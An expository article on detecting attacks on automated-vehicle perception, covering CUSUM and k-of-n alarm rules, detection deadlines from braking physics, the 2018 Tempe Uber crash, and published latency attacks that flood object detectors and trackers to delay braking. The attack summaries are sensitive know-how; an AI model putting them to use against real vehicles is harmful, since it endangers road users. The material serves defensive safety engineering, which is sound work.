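# Detection delay and time to collision in multi-frame attack detection

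## Why waiting for more frames both helps and endangers

In multi-frame attack detection, a program monitors an automated vehicle's camera images, or laser range scans from its lidar, and raises an alarm when several successive frames together suggest that someone is deceiving the vehicle's perception. One frame is often not enough to distinguish an attack from glare, rain or an odd-looking van, so a detector that gathers evidence over more frames raises fewer false alarms. But the vehicle keeps moving while the detector waits, and at 20 m/s and 20 frames per second it travels another metre with each additional frame.

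The theory behind such detectors is older than automated driving. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page, who wanted to notice quickly when a factory process had gone wrong. The problem still has the same form. Measurements arrive one at a time, their statistical behaviour changes at some unknown moment, and an observer tries to detect the change quickly while keeping false alarms below a chosen limit. A late alarm in a factory means more scrap, but on a road the alarm becomes useless after a certain point.

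### From a frame to the brakes

Most camera-based driving systems process each frame in the same order. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle, person or sign it finds. A tracker then links the boxes across frames by estimating where each known object should have moved since the last frame and matching new boxes to those estimates by overlap or appearance. According to *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), prediction then turns the linked detections into future trajectories, and planning acts on them. *TrackShield* (2026) puts the usual time limit for perception at 33 to 100 milliseconds per frame. The simulated vehicle in *AdROD* (2026) runs its perception and control loop at 20 frames a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per frame and amounts to 72,000 frames in an hour of driving.

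The tracker keeps an object in memory for a while when no box matches it, so an error in one frame often doesn't change what the vehicle does. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which an attack on the object detector alone might have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracks. This gives a defender some leeway. But the same memory can preserve a mistake. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, lists an attack that disturbs only a few scattered frames and leaves the tracker wrong for long afterwards.

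Attacks on perception aim to cause different errors. A *hiding attack* makes perception miss a real object, so the vehicle may drive into it. A *phantom attack* makes perception report an object or sign that isn't there, for instance by projecting its image onto the road, so the vehicle may brake hard or swerve for no reason.

An attack detector runs beside this pipeline and computes a *per-frame score*, a number for each frame that tends to be higher when perception is under attack. One way to compute the score is to check whether overlapping cameras agree and whether successive frames fit together. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise these two kinds of consistency. Some clean frames score high and some attacked frames score low, so the detector needs a rule for deciding from a run of scores when to raise an alarm.

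*Attack onset* is the first frame the attack affects. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of frames, from onset to the alarm, and it measures how fast the rule works.

### One noisy sequence under two rules

Suppose clean frames have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacked frames have scores with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. In a hypothetical drive, the first ten frames are all clean and score 0.4, −0.9, 0.1, −0.3, 1.1, 2.3, −0.6, −1.2, 0.5 and −0.4. An attack begins at frame 13.

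| Frame | Attacked? | Score | Average of the last ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | no | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 12 | no | −0.8 | 0.09 |
| 13 | yes | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| 14 | yes | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| 15 | yes | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 16 | yes | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 17 | yes | 2.1 | 0.78 |
| 18 | yes | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 19 | yes | 1.6 | 1.31 |
| 20 | yes | 2.2 | 1.57 |

One rule raises an alarm whenever a single score exceeds 2. It catches the attack at frame 13 with no delay, but it has already raised a false alarm at frame 6. Another rule raises an alarm when the average of the last ten scores exceeds 1. The stray 2.3 at frame 6 has little effect on that average, which is 0.10 at frame 10. But the average also responds slowly to the attack, because at frame 13 nine of its ten scores are from before the attack. It crosses 1 at frame 18, five frames after onset. That delay is a quarter of a second, or 5 m of travel at 20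 m/s.

If the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean frames score above 2, which causes about 1,600 false alarms an hour, or one every couple of seconds. The ten-frame average exceeds 1 in about 56 of the hour's 72,000 frames, and these come in clusters because neighbouring averages share nine of their ten scores. No driver would tolerate either rule, but the second is much closer to being usable.

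One might hope to rescue the single-frame rule by raising its threshold. To exceed the threshold as rarely on clean frames as the average does, the rule would need a threshold of about 3.2, and only about one attacked frame in eight scores that high. The typical wait would then be eight attacked frames, against about five for the average. So at an equal tolerance for false alarms, gathering evidence is the faster course here. (This assumes that the noise in one frame is independent of the noise in the next. Glare that lasts half a second spoils ten scores together, and averaging them then helps much less.)

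The single-frame rule is essentially Shewhart's control chart. Page developed *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) to address its weakness. CUSUM adds up evidence of a change, resets to zero when the sum turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Unlike the ten-frame average, it doesn't need a fixed number of frames, so a few very suspicious ones can trigger an alarm early.

How long any such test must wait depends on how different attacked frames look from normal ones. A score's log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more likely that score is under attack than without one. *Information per frame* is the average log-likelihood ratio of an attacked frame, which equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of attacked from normal scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, it is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard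 deviations. For the sequence above, the information per frame is 2.

Veeravalli and Banerjee provide two cases with much less information per sample. In the first, the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, so each sample carries only 0.005. The change is not visible in their plot, and their test takes around 500 samples to find it, which would be 25 seconds of video at 20 frames a second. In the second, the mean moves by one full standard deviation, which gives 0.5 per sample, and they simulated the test at several thresholds. With a 12% chance of raising the alarm before the change had happened, the average delay was about 7 samples. With a chance of 5.6 in a million, it was about 28. The false alarm probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000 while the delay quadrupled, but at the same frame rate, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 21 m during the 21 extra frames.

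Those percentages depend on an assumption about when the change is likely to come, which nobody can supply for an attack. The usual substitute is the *average run length*, the mean number of attack-free frames before a false alarm. At 20 frames a second, an average run length of 72,000 means one false alarm per hour of driving, on average.

### Two clocks

Classical theory assumes that a change is permanent and that the observer has as long as needed to detect it. Neither assumption holds for an attack on a moving vehicle, and each failure separately limits the evidence available.

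The first limit on how long a detector can wait for more frames is the *time to collision*, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, assuming that speed stays constant. The emergency-braking regulation on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, defines the term in the same way. For example, a stationary car 40 m ahead of a vehicle doing 20 m/s is 2 seconds away. The detector must raise an alarm by the *detection deadline*, the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time to avoid the hazard. This deadline precedes the collision by the time the vehicle needs to respond and slow down, which must be calculated separately.

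A test with a short average delay can still miss a deadline on the occasions that matter, so *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends measuring the probability of detection within a fixed interval instead. Here that interval is the *success window*, the number of frames after onset within which an alarm counts as a detection. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) seeks the test most likely to raise its alarm inside the window, among all tests whose average run length is at least some chosen value.

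The attacker sets the second limit by deciding how long the attack lasts. After it stops, new frames are clean and add no evidence of it. The alarm may still come later, since a test can retain the evidence it accumulated during the attack. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) treats this case separately from the problem in which any alarm after a prescribed time counts as a complete miss. A detector on a vehicle faces both problems.

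The *usable frames* are the attacked frames that arrive before the detection deadline, so their number depends on whether the attack or the time allowed for detection ends first. If the deadline is one second after onset, allowing 20 frames, an attack lasting three seconds supplies all 20, and its last two seconds don't help the detector. An attack lasting 0.4 seconds supplies only 8. In the sequence above, an attack that ended after frame 15 would have supplied three usable frames, with scores totaling 6.6. With seven clean scores near zero in the same window, the ten-frame average would have reached about 0.66 and then fallen, probably without raising an alarm. The crude single-frame rule would have detected the same attack at its first frame.

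In driving, such short attacks can cause harm even after they end. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway following in which the vehicle ahead briefly vanished from perception. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds, or eight frames at 20 a second, delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions came after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a newly detected object. The smallest time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds under normal perception to 0.7. These are simulations of one kind of controller, and another might recover faster. Engineers in some other fields treat short faults as harmless. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), which deals with satellite navigation, fixes the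 duration of a fault at the permitted alert time, on the ground that a shorter fault has limited or negligible effect.

### The Tempe crash

A crash that involved no attack shows the danger of waiting for confirmation. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

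| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It now sees a bicycle fully in its path and recognises an emergency; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
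| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

(Fortune (2018), reporting on the Board's preliminary findings, put the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report has 1.2.)

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than the system allowed. During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could take over, but the system gave no alert. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. The reasoning is the same as for the ten-frame average. At 20 frames a second, the pause would provide 20 frames of evidence,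 but in Tempe it used up one of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

Other factors besides that second contributed to the death. The system had already failed for 4.4 seconds to predict the pedestrian's path, partly because it discarded her tracking history each time it changed her classification. By the time it detected the emergency, preventing the collision required harder braking than the system was designed to apply, and it was also designed not to brake at maximum only to lessen an impact. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash.

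Still, a second at that range could matter a lot. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, under 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the impact point, hardly earlier than when Uber's system recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors.

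The Board accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it objected that the pause, particularly combined with a design that did not brake merely to soften an impact, reduced the layers of protection around a system that was bound to make mistakes. Uber later shortened the pause in steps and then removed it. It reported no resulting increase in false alarms, though by then its test vehicles were driving at no more than 25 mph.

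## Working out the time available before a hazard

Uber's system in Tempe did not have time to spend a second checking. Whether another vehicle would have time depends on its speed, its brakes and its distance from the hazard when the attack begins. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out that the industry's levels of driving automation set no universal deadline for perception, because the acceptable delay varies with speed, braking distance, sensor rate and control policy. A designer therefore has to calculate the deadline for each kind of situation.

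### A stationary obstacle

Suppose a hiding attack makes perception miss a stationary car at distance d, while the vehicle travels at speed v and can brake at a constant deceleration a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it can cover the rest of the distance before the brakes must act. Dividing that remainder by the speed gives the *slack*, the time left before braking must start:

slack = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

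Here d is the distance at attack onset. If a patch on the car hides it from the beginning, onset is the first frame in which the perception system would have detected the car without the patch.

The detector cannot use all of the slack. The computer has to process the alarm and send a command, and the brakes then take time to build up force. If deceleration rises evenly from zero to its full value, the vehicle travels almost exactly as far as if it had coasted for half the build-up time and then braked fully. The examples below therefore assume a latency of 0.4 seconds, made up of 0.2 seconds of processing and half of a 0.4-second build-up.

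At 20 m/s and 6 m/s² the braking distance is 33.3 m. The last column counts whole frames at 20 a second.

| Distance at onset | Time to collision | Slack | Slack minus 0.4 s latency | Frames before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5.00 s | 3.33 s | 2.93 s | 58 |
| 80 m | 4.00 s | 2.33 s | 1.93 s | 38 |
| 60 m | 3.00 s | 1.33 s | 0.93 s | 18 |
| 45 m | 2.25 s | 0.58 s | 0.18 s | 3 |
| 40 m | 2.00 s | 0.33 s | none | 0 |

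The table shows that time to collision badly overstates the time available. The slack formula can also be written as d/v − v/(2a), where the first term is the time to collision. The second term is 1.67 seconds at this speed, and latency brings the overstatement to 2.07 seconds, or about 41 frames, at every distance. A designer who relied on time to collision would still have more than half the expected frames at 100 m, but only 3 of the expected 45 at 45 m. At 40 m, with two seconds to collision, the car is already too close for this vehicle to stop in time.

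*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time to collision to work by Hayward in 1972, and defines *time to brake* as the time until braking must start to avoid a collision. This is the slack before subtracting latency. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) extends the idea to any manoeuvre, defining *time to react* as the time until the last moment when at least one of braking, steering or accelerating could still avoid a collision.

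Steering can allow a later alarm than braking. Moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes one second at any speed, whereas the braking term v/(2a) grows with speed and is 1.67 seconds at 20 m/s. With the obstacle at 45 m, a swerve would leave 17 frames instead of 3. But a swerve needs an empty lane beside the vehicle, and the perception system under attack would have to confirm that the lane is empty. Braking in a straight line is therefore the safer assumption when setting a deadline.

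The result also depends on braking deceleration and speed. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the obstacle at 80 m leaves 22 frames, and the one at 45 m leaves none. On a dry road at 30 m/s, even an obstacle at 80 m leaves no frames. At 10 m/s, an obstacle at 45 m leaves 65 frames, so slowing down early can give a detector more time when its output is still uncertain.

At 20 m/s, an alarm one frame past the deadline leaves the vehicle a metre short of the stopping distance it needs, and it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). If the alarm is five frames late, the impact speed is 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). A late alarm still reduces the harm, provided that the vehicle brakes even when it can no longer avoid the impact.

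### Vehicles ahead and behind

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant lower speed, the same formula works with the closing speed in place of v, because the attacked vehicle only has to slow to that lower speed. With the attacked vehicle at 20 m/s, the one ahead at 10 m/s and 45 m between them, the detector has 65 frames.

The harder case is a vehicle ahead that brakes to a stop just as the attack hides it. It still travels its own stopping distance, which adds to the gap g. If its speed is v₁ and its deceleration a₁, then:

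slack = (g + v₁²/(2a₁) − v²/(2a)) / v

This holds when the follower is at least as fast at the start and brakes no harder. If both vehicles have the same speed and the same brakes, the stopping distances cancel and the slack is g/v, the following gap in seconds. A 30 m gap at 20 m/s gives 1.5 seconds, which leaves 22 frames after latency. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 6 m/s², that falls to 13 frames. Time to collision is useless here because the closing speed is zero when the vehicle ahead starts braking, which makes the time to collision infinite.

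In a phantom attack, the danger comes from the vehicle behind. Suppose the attacked vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for an object that isn't there, and a driver following at the same speed brakes equally hard after a 1.5-second reaction time. If the attacked vehicle releases its brakes after t seconds, the gap shrinks by 6 × 1.5 × t, or 9t metres, before the two speeds match. A car following 20 m behind will hit it unless the braking ends within 2.2 seconds. Allowing 0.4 seconds to cancel the braking leaves 36 frames for detection after braking begins, plus any that passed before the tracker and planner responded to the phantom. With only 10 m between the cars, 14 frames remain. Hard braking can injure passengers well before that, so a designer may want an earlier deadline.

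### Drifting out of the lane

An attack on lane detection can make the vehicle steer gently off course with nothing ahead of it at all. The relevant distance is then sideways. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has a margin of 0.85 m on each side. If the attack gives it a small constant heading error, it drifts at a lateral speed u, equal to its forward speed times the sine of the error. Correcting the drift takes some sideways room, just as stopping takes some road, so the formula keeps its shape:

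slack = (m − u²/(2b)) / u

where m is the margin and b is the lateral acceleration available for the correction. With b at 2 m/s² and the usual 0.4 seconds of latency, a heading error of one degree at 20 m/s leaves 38 frames before the car can no longer stay in its lane. Two degrees leave 12, and three degrees leave 3.

If the attack makes the car turn steadily instead, the drift starts slowly and then speeds up. At a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², the car must begin correcting within 1.06 seconds, which leaves 13 frames after subtracting latency. The early frames are the least informative because the car has barely moved from its proper path.

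If there is oncoming traffic in the next lane, the moment the vehicle crosses the lane line is a sensible deadline for detecting the attack. Crossing the line is not itself a crash, and on an empty road it may not lead to one.

### The fault tolerant time interval

Car makers already budget time in this way for component failures. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2018 edition's definition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, assuming no safety mechanism intervenes. A safety mechanism must detect the fault and react to it within this interval, so engineers divide the interval into detection time and reaction time. Texas Instruments,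 for example, tells users of one of its microcontrollers to run the chip's checks often enough for it to reach a safe state before the interval ends.

The same division fits an attack. The attack's onset replaces the fault, detection delay is the first part, and the latency between alarm and braking is the second. The engineer has to decide how to divide the time. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticizes ISO 26262 for calling for the partition but giving very little guidance on making it.

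The end of the interval is also open to interpretation. According to Jones and colleagues, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. For the obstacle at 80 m, a better choice is to end the interval at the last moment when braking can still prevent the collision, 2.33 seconds after onset, and to count full braking as the safe state. After 0.4 seconds of latency, this leaves the 38 frames in the table for detection. If the interval instead ends at the collision, it lasts 4 seconds, and subtracting the latency and the 3.33 seconds needed to stop leaves only 0.27 seconds, or 5 frames. That subtraction is wrong because a braking vehicle takes longer to reach the obstacle than one travelling at constant speed.

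Jones and colleagues propose measuring the end point instead. Their method combines proximity, relative speed, acceleration and conditions such as visibility into a hazard score from 0 to 100. Engineers choose a threshold for each type of hazard, inject faults in tests or simulations, and time how long the score takes to cross it. They use the shortest time as the interval. The result still depends on the chosen threshold, but the choice is written down, so an assessor can question it.

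These intervals can be very short. A blog post on functional safety, *FTTI* (2024), gives 500 milliseconds for unintended acceleration, as an illustration, not a figure from the standard. If the reaction took 400 milliseconds, detection would have to finish in two frames.

Two differences limit the comparison with attacks. First, engineers fix the interval during design, as the minimum over all the hazardous events a fault might cause. A detector held to one fixed deadline would have to meet the 3-frame limit that applies at 45 m even when the road is clear for 100 m. It could instead estimate the deadline while driving, but an attack might also corrupt the distances it used. Second, a printed patch can fool a camera system in which no component has failed, so the safety case for component faults is little evidence of safety under attack, even if the same arithmetic applies.

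### When the attacker lengthens the latency

The calculations so far treat the 0.4 seconds of latency as constant, but an attacker may be able to increase it. A *latency attack* gives perception so much extra work that its results arrive late. The first such attacks targeted object detectors, which propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. The time this step (non-maximum suppression) takes can grow with the square of the number of boxes. *Overload* (2023) altered images so that a detector on a small Nvidia computer usually proposed more than 20,000 false objects. The detector's normal processing time of about 16 milliseconds increased about 13-fold.

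Many detectors limit the number of boxes they pass on, which protects the later stages. *SlowTrack*, a 2024 AI conference paper by Ma, Wang and colleagues, gets around this limit by attacking the tracker's memory of lost objects. The attack fills one region of the image with false boxes, then moves to another, and returns to each region just before the tracker would delete its objects. No frame exceeds the limit, but the tracker accumulates objects and has to compare every new box with all of them.

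SlowTrack raised processing time from about 21 to 1,082 milliseconds per frame with SORT, a common tracker, and a graphics card that real automated vehicles have used. The Overload attack reached 411 milliseconds on the same equipment. SlowTrack's average slowdown across four perception systems, three graphics cards and two sets of videos was 28.4 times. When Ma and colleagues put the measured delay into a driving simulator, the vehicle crashed in about 95% of runs, and in none without an attack. But the attacker had to know the detector's internals and change the camera image digitally, and the paper does not establish whether the attack would work on a road.

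In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea outdoors, using a projector costing about $500 to show a repeating video of patterns on surfaces in two car park scenes. They filmed the scenes from the position of a passing vehicle and ran the recordings through three perception systems. The patterns produced false boxes of different shapes so that the tracker would store them separately instead of matching them with one another. Processing took an average of 2.46 seconds per frame, ranging from 0.8 to 5.7, compared with 0.037 seconds on ordinary driving videos. Most of the false objects never appeared in the tracker's output, where they might have made the vehicle stop. The reported 97% rate of collisions and missed stop signs again comes from simulators with the delay added, not from a vehicle driving past the projector.

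When detection is delayed, the result describes an earlier scene. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) increased the inference time of a different type of detector from about 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds. They noted that the vehicle then responds to the scene as it was three seconds earlier. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 60 m in that time.

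Newer results are more mixed. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes an independent re-evaluation of four attacks on non-maximum suppression, including Overload. The attacks did not transfer between detector versions or sizes, and when suppression ran on a graphics processor, they could not produce enough boxes to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The survey also reports that SlowTrack, tested with another tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin embedded computer, raised tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds, still far below a second. However, an attack on cooperative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data by radio, pushed processing past 3 seconds per frame on a real vehicle testbed.

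Many recent detectors have no suppression step. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed in *TrackFlood* that an attacker can still use these detectors to flood the tracker that follows. On the same Jetson computer, with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 in each pixel channel, processing with the ByteTrack tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and never missed a 33-millisecond deadline. Changes of up to 32 levels slowed another tracker, OC-SORT, by up to 13.5 times, and it then missed every deadline.

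The next table shows the frame budget left at 20 m/s after subtracting these delays, assuming that the alarm has to wait for the slowed perception system before the vehicle can brake.

| Latency attack | Added delay | Frames at 80 m | Frames at 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| Gu and colleagues, ByteTrack, 8 levels | under 0.005 s | 38 | 3 |
| Gu and colleagues, OC-SORT, 32 levels | about 0.10 s | 36 | 1 |
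| SlowTrack on the Jetson computer | 0.14 s | 35 | 0 |
| SlowTrack with SORT | 1.06 s | 17 | 0 |
| SlowPerception, average | 2.42 s | 0 | 0 |

A delay of 0.14 seconds hardly matters when the obstacle is 80 m away, but it uses up most of the 0.18 seconds available at 45 m. With SlowPerception's average delay, the detector would have no time unless the obstacle were more than about 90 m away.

Even the 17 frames in the fifth row may not all be usable. The camera still delivers them, but a detector that reads its scores from the tracker's output receives only one result every 1.08 seconds, and only 0.87 seconds remain. A detector that works directly on the camera images, on its own processor, would receive all 17. If its alarm could also reach the brakes without passing through the slowed system, the added delay would no longer count and the budget would return to 38 frames. Where the detector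 is connected can therefore matter more than which statistical test it runs.

Large slowdowns are easy to notice because processing time can be used as a per-frame score. According to the survey, a monitor that checks only the quality of perception's output may miss them. With SORT, clean frames took about 21 milliseconds to process and attacked frames took over a second, so a timer set to 100 milliseconds would raise an alarm after two frame intervals. Smaller slowdowns are harder to distinguish from those caused by a crowded street.

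A designer can also limit the tracker's work instead of detecting the attack. Gu and colleagues capped the number of detections passed to the tracker, keeping the ones with the highest confidence. For one detector, a cap of ten reduced the slowdown from 1.08 times to 1.01 times, but it let through only 42% of the detections on clean frames. An attacker who gave false objects higher confidence than real ones could use the cap to hide a car.

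## Choosing a false alarm rate and counting the frames it costs

When a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and a stationary car is 80 m ahead, its attack detector has 38 frames in which to detect an attack. The number of frames it needs depends on the allowed false alarm rate, so a designer has to fix that rate before setting any threshold.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the vehicle responds. If the alarm triggers hard braking, it has the same effect as a successful phantom attack, and a car close behind may hit the vehicle. If the vehicle only eases off the accelerator, the harm is much smaller, so a designer can allow more false alarms. Needless braking also annoys drivers, who may switch the system off and lose its protection. But avoiding false alarms also carries risk, as Uber's one-second pause showed in Tempe.

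A false alarm rate that sounds low for one car may still produce many false alarms across a fleet. If a million vehicles each drive for an hour a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means 1,000 false alarms a day, and one per 100,000 hours means ten. Real attacks are probably rare. If a vehicle meets one attack in 100,000 hours, which is purely a guess, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 hours would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, even if it caught every attack.

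### From frame errors to alarms an hour

At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of clean frames raises 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. To reduce that to one an hour, a single-frame rule would need a false alarm rate of 0.0014% per frame.

The average run length is also only the mean wait for a false alarm. For most tests the wait is roughly exponentially distributed, so a detector that averages one false alarm an hour has about a 15% chance of raising one in the first ten minutes.

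A common remedy is the *k-of-n rule*, which raises an alarm when at least k of the last n frames look suspicious. If 1% of clean frames look suspicious and errors in different frames are independent, two suspicious frames in a row occur about seven times an hour, and three in a row about once every 14 hours. The rule "3 of the last 6" allows gaps between suspicious frames, so it gives a false alarm about every hour and a half, but it detects attacks faster than requiring three in a row. If each attacked frame has a 70% chance of looking suspicious, getting three in a row takes 6.4 frames on average, while getting 3 of the last 6 takes about 4.3.

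Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, used k-of-n rules on a small two-wheeled robot. In every control cycle, their detector uses the last command to predict where the robot should be, compares the prediction with readings from three sensors, and runs a statistical test on the difference. The k-of-n rule keeps a bump in the floor from setting off an alarm. The researchers attacked the robot in 11 ways, for example by jamming a wheel, falsifying its position signal or cutting the lidar's cable, and made nine runs without an attack. After comparing several window sizes on these 20 runs, they chose 2 of 2 for attacks on the sensors and 3 of 6 for attacks on the wheels.

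The average delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for wheel attacks. The paper's abstract gives an average delay within 0.40 seconds for each attack, which does not match the wheel results. The test statistic usually crossed its threshold in the first cycle after the attack began, so the window accounted for most of the delay. In 0.61 seconds, the robot travels 3 cm at its speed of about 0.05 m/s, while a car at 20 m/s travels 12 m. Guo and colleagues point out that faster robots run faster control cycles, which would shorten the delay, but a six-frame window at 20 frames a second still lasts 0.3 seconds.

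Their error rates, 0.86% false positives and 0.97% false negatives, are shares of time instants, and most of the errors came from the window, which produces some whenever an attack starts or stops. The rates therefore can't be converted into alarms per hour of attack-free driving. The settings give a better idea. The test for wheel attacks would in theory flag 5% of clean cycles. If errors are independent, a 3-of-6 rule at 20 cycles a second would then raise a false alarm about every 50 seconds. This hardly mattered for the robot, because its start and goal were 2.2 m apart and a run lasted around a minute, but it would make a car undrivable.

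An attacker can also exploit a fixed window. An attack that disturbs every other frame never triggers a 2-of-2 rule, however large the disturbance. Guo and colleagues considered an attacker who keeps switching targets so that each disturbance is filtered out as a passing fault. They judged that such short disturbances could do little to the robot, but a car can tolerate less error.

### Errors that come in bursts

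All these sums assumed independent errors, but low sun or a wet lens usually spoils several frames in a row.

Suppose that 1% of clean frames still look suspicious, but each error now has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 720 errors an hour then come in about 360 bursts, averaging two frames each. One burst in four (0.5 × 0.5) reaches a third frame, so three errors in a row occur about 90 times an hour, compared with once in 14 hours when errors are independent. The false alarm rate is more than 1,200 times higher, even though the frame error rate is the same.

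Lengthening the window also helps much less against bursts. Each additional frame required in a row only halves the false alarms, whereas with independent errors it makes them about 100 times rarer. To get back to roughly one false alarm in 14 hours, the rule would have to require 13 or 14 suspicious frames in a row. That would take two-thirds of a second, or most of the 18 frames available with the obstacle at 60 m.

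A designer therefore needs to know how long errors last as well as how common they are. A frame error rate measured on shuffled images, as is usual when training a classifier, does not show how long errors last. Their duration has to be measured on continuous recordings of attack-free driving, which are also used to verify the final false alarm rate.

### CUSUM step by step

A k-of-n rule reduces each score to a yes or no, so a score barely over the limit counts as much as an enormous one. CUSUM keeps the size of the evidence. For each new frame it does the following:

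1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of the frame's score, which is positive if the score is more likely under attack and negative if it is more likely without one.
2. Add it to the running sum.
3. If the sum is below zero, set it to zero.
4. If the sum has reached the threshold h, raise an alarm.

The log-likelihood ratio is negative on average for clean frames, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average for attacked frames, so the sum climbs. The reset prevents a long drive without an attack from building up a large negative sum that attacked frames would first have to cancel.

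We can apply the test to the earlier drive, in which the attack began at frame 13 and scores centred on 0 when clean and 2 when attacked. For two bell curves of equal width, the log-likelihood ratio is a linear function of the score, in this case twice the score, minus 2. The sum is zero after frame 4 and stays at zero from frame 7 to frame 12.

| Frame | Attacked? | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Sum |
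|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | no | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | no | −0.6 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 12 | no | −0.8 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 13 | yes | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | yes | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 15 | yes | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 16 | yes | 0.8 | −0.4 | 6.8 |
| 17 | yes | 2.1 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| 18 | yes | 3.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

With a threshold of 11.2, the alarm comes at frame 18, the same frame as with the ten-frame average. But that average exceeded its limit in about 56 clean frames an hour, while this CUSUM is guaranteed to average no more than one false alarm an hour. The stray 2.3 at frame 6, which set off the single-frame rule, no longer affected the sum after the next frame. The sum also shows when the attack most likely began, which is the frame after its last zero, here frame 13. If the attack had stopped after frame 15, the sum would have peaked at 7.2 and fallen without raising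 an alarm.

The threshold of 11.2 is the natural logarithm of 72,000, the number of frames in an hour. By a general property of likelihood ratios, a total that starts from zero has a chance of at most e^−h of ever reaching h on clean scores. The total can start again from zero after each reset, so the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h frames. Setting h to the logarithm of the desired average run length therefore guarantees at least that run length, provided that the model of clean scores is right and frames are independent. The resulting threshold is somewhat cautious. For these bell curves, the standard approximations give one false alarm in about five hours at 11.2, and a threshold of about 9.5 would be enough for one an hour. The lower threshold would not have raised the alarm earlier in this run, because the sum at frame 17 was only 9.0.

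CUSUM detects an attack in considerably fewer frames than counting does. If a designer tunes a three-in-a-row rule on the same scores to give one false alarm an hour, each of the three frames has to score above about 1.97. Only half of the attacked frames do, so the rule needs about 13 attacked frames on average, compared with between 5 and 6 for CUSUM.

However, CUSUM depends more on its model. A single score of 6.6 would add 11.2 and set off the alarm by itself. If clean scores followed a bell curve, they would practically never be that high, but a real camera on a car leaving a tunnel might produce such a score every day. Capping the amount that one frame can add prevents these single-frame alarms but slightly slows the response to blatant attacks.

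### What each false alarm rate costs

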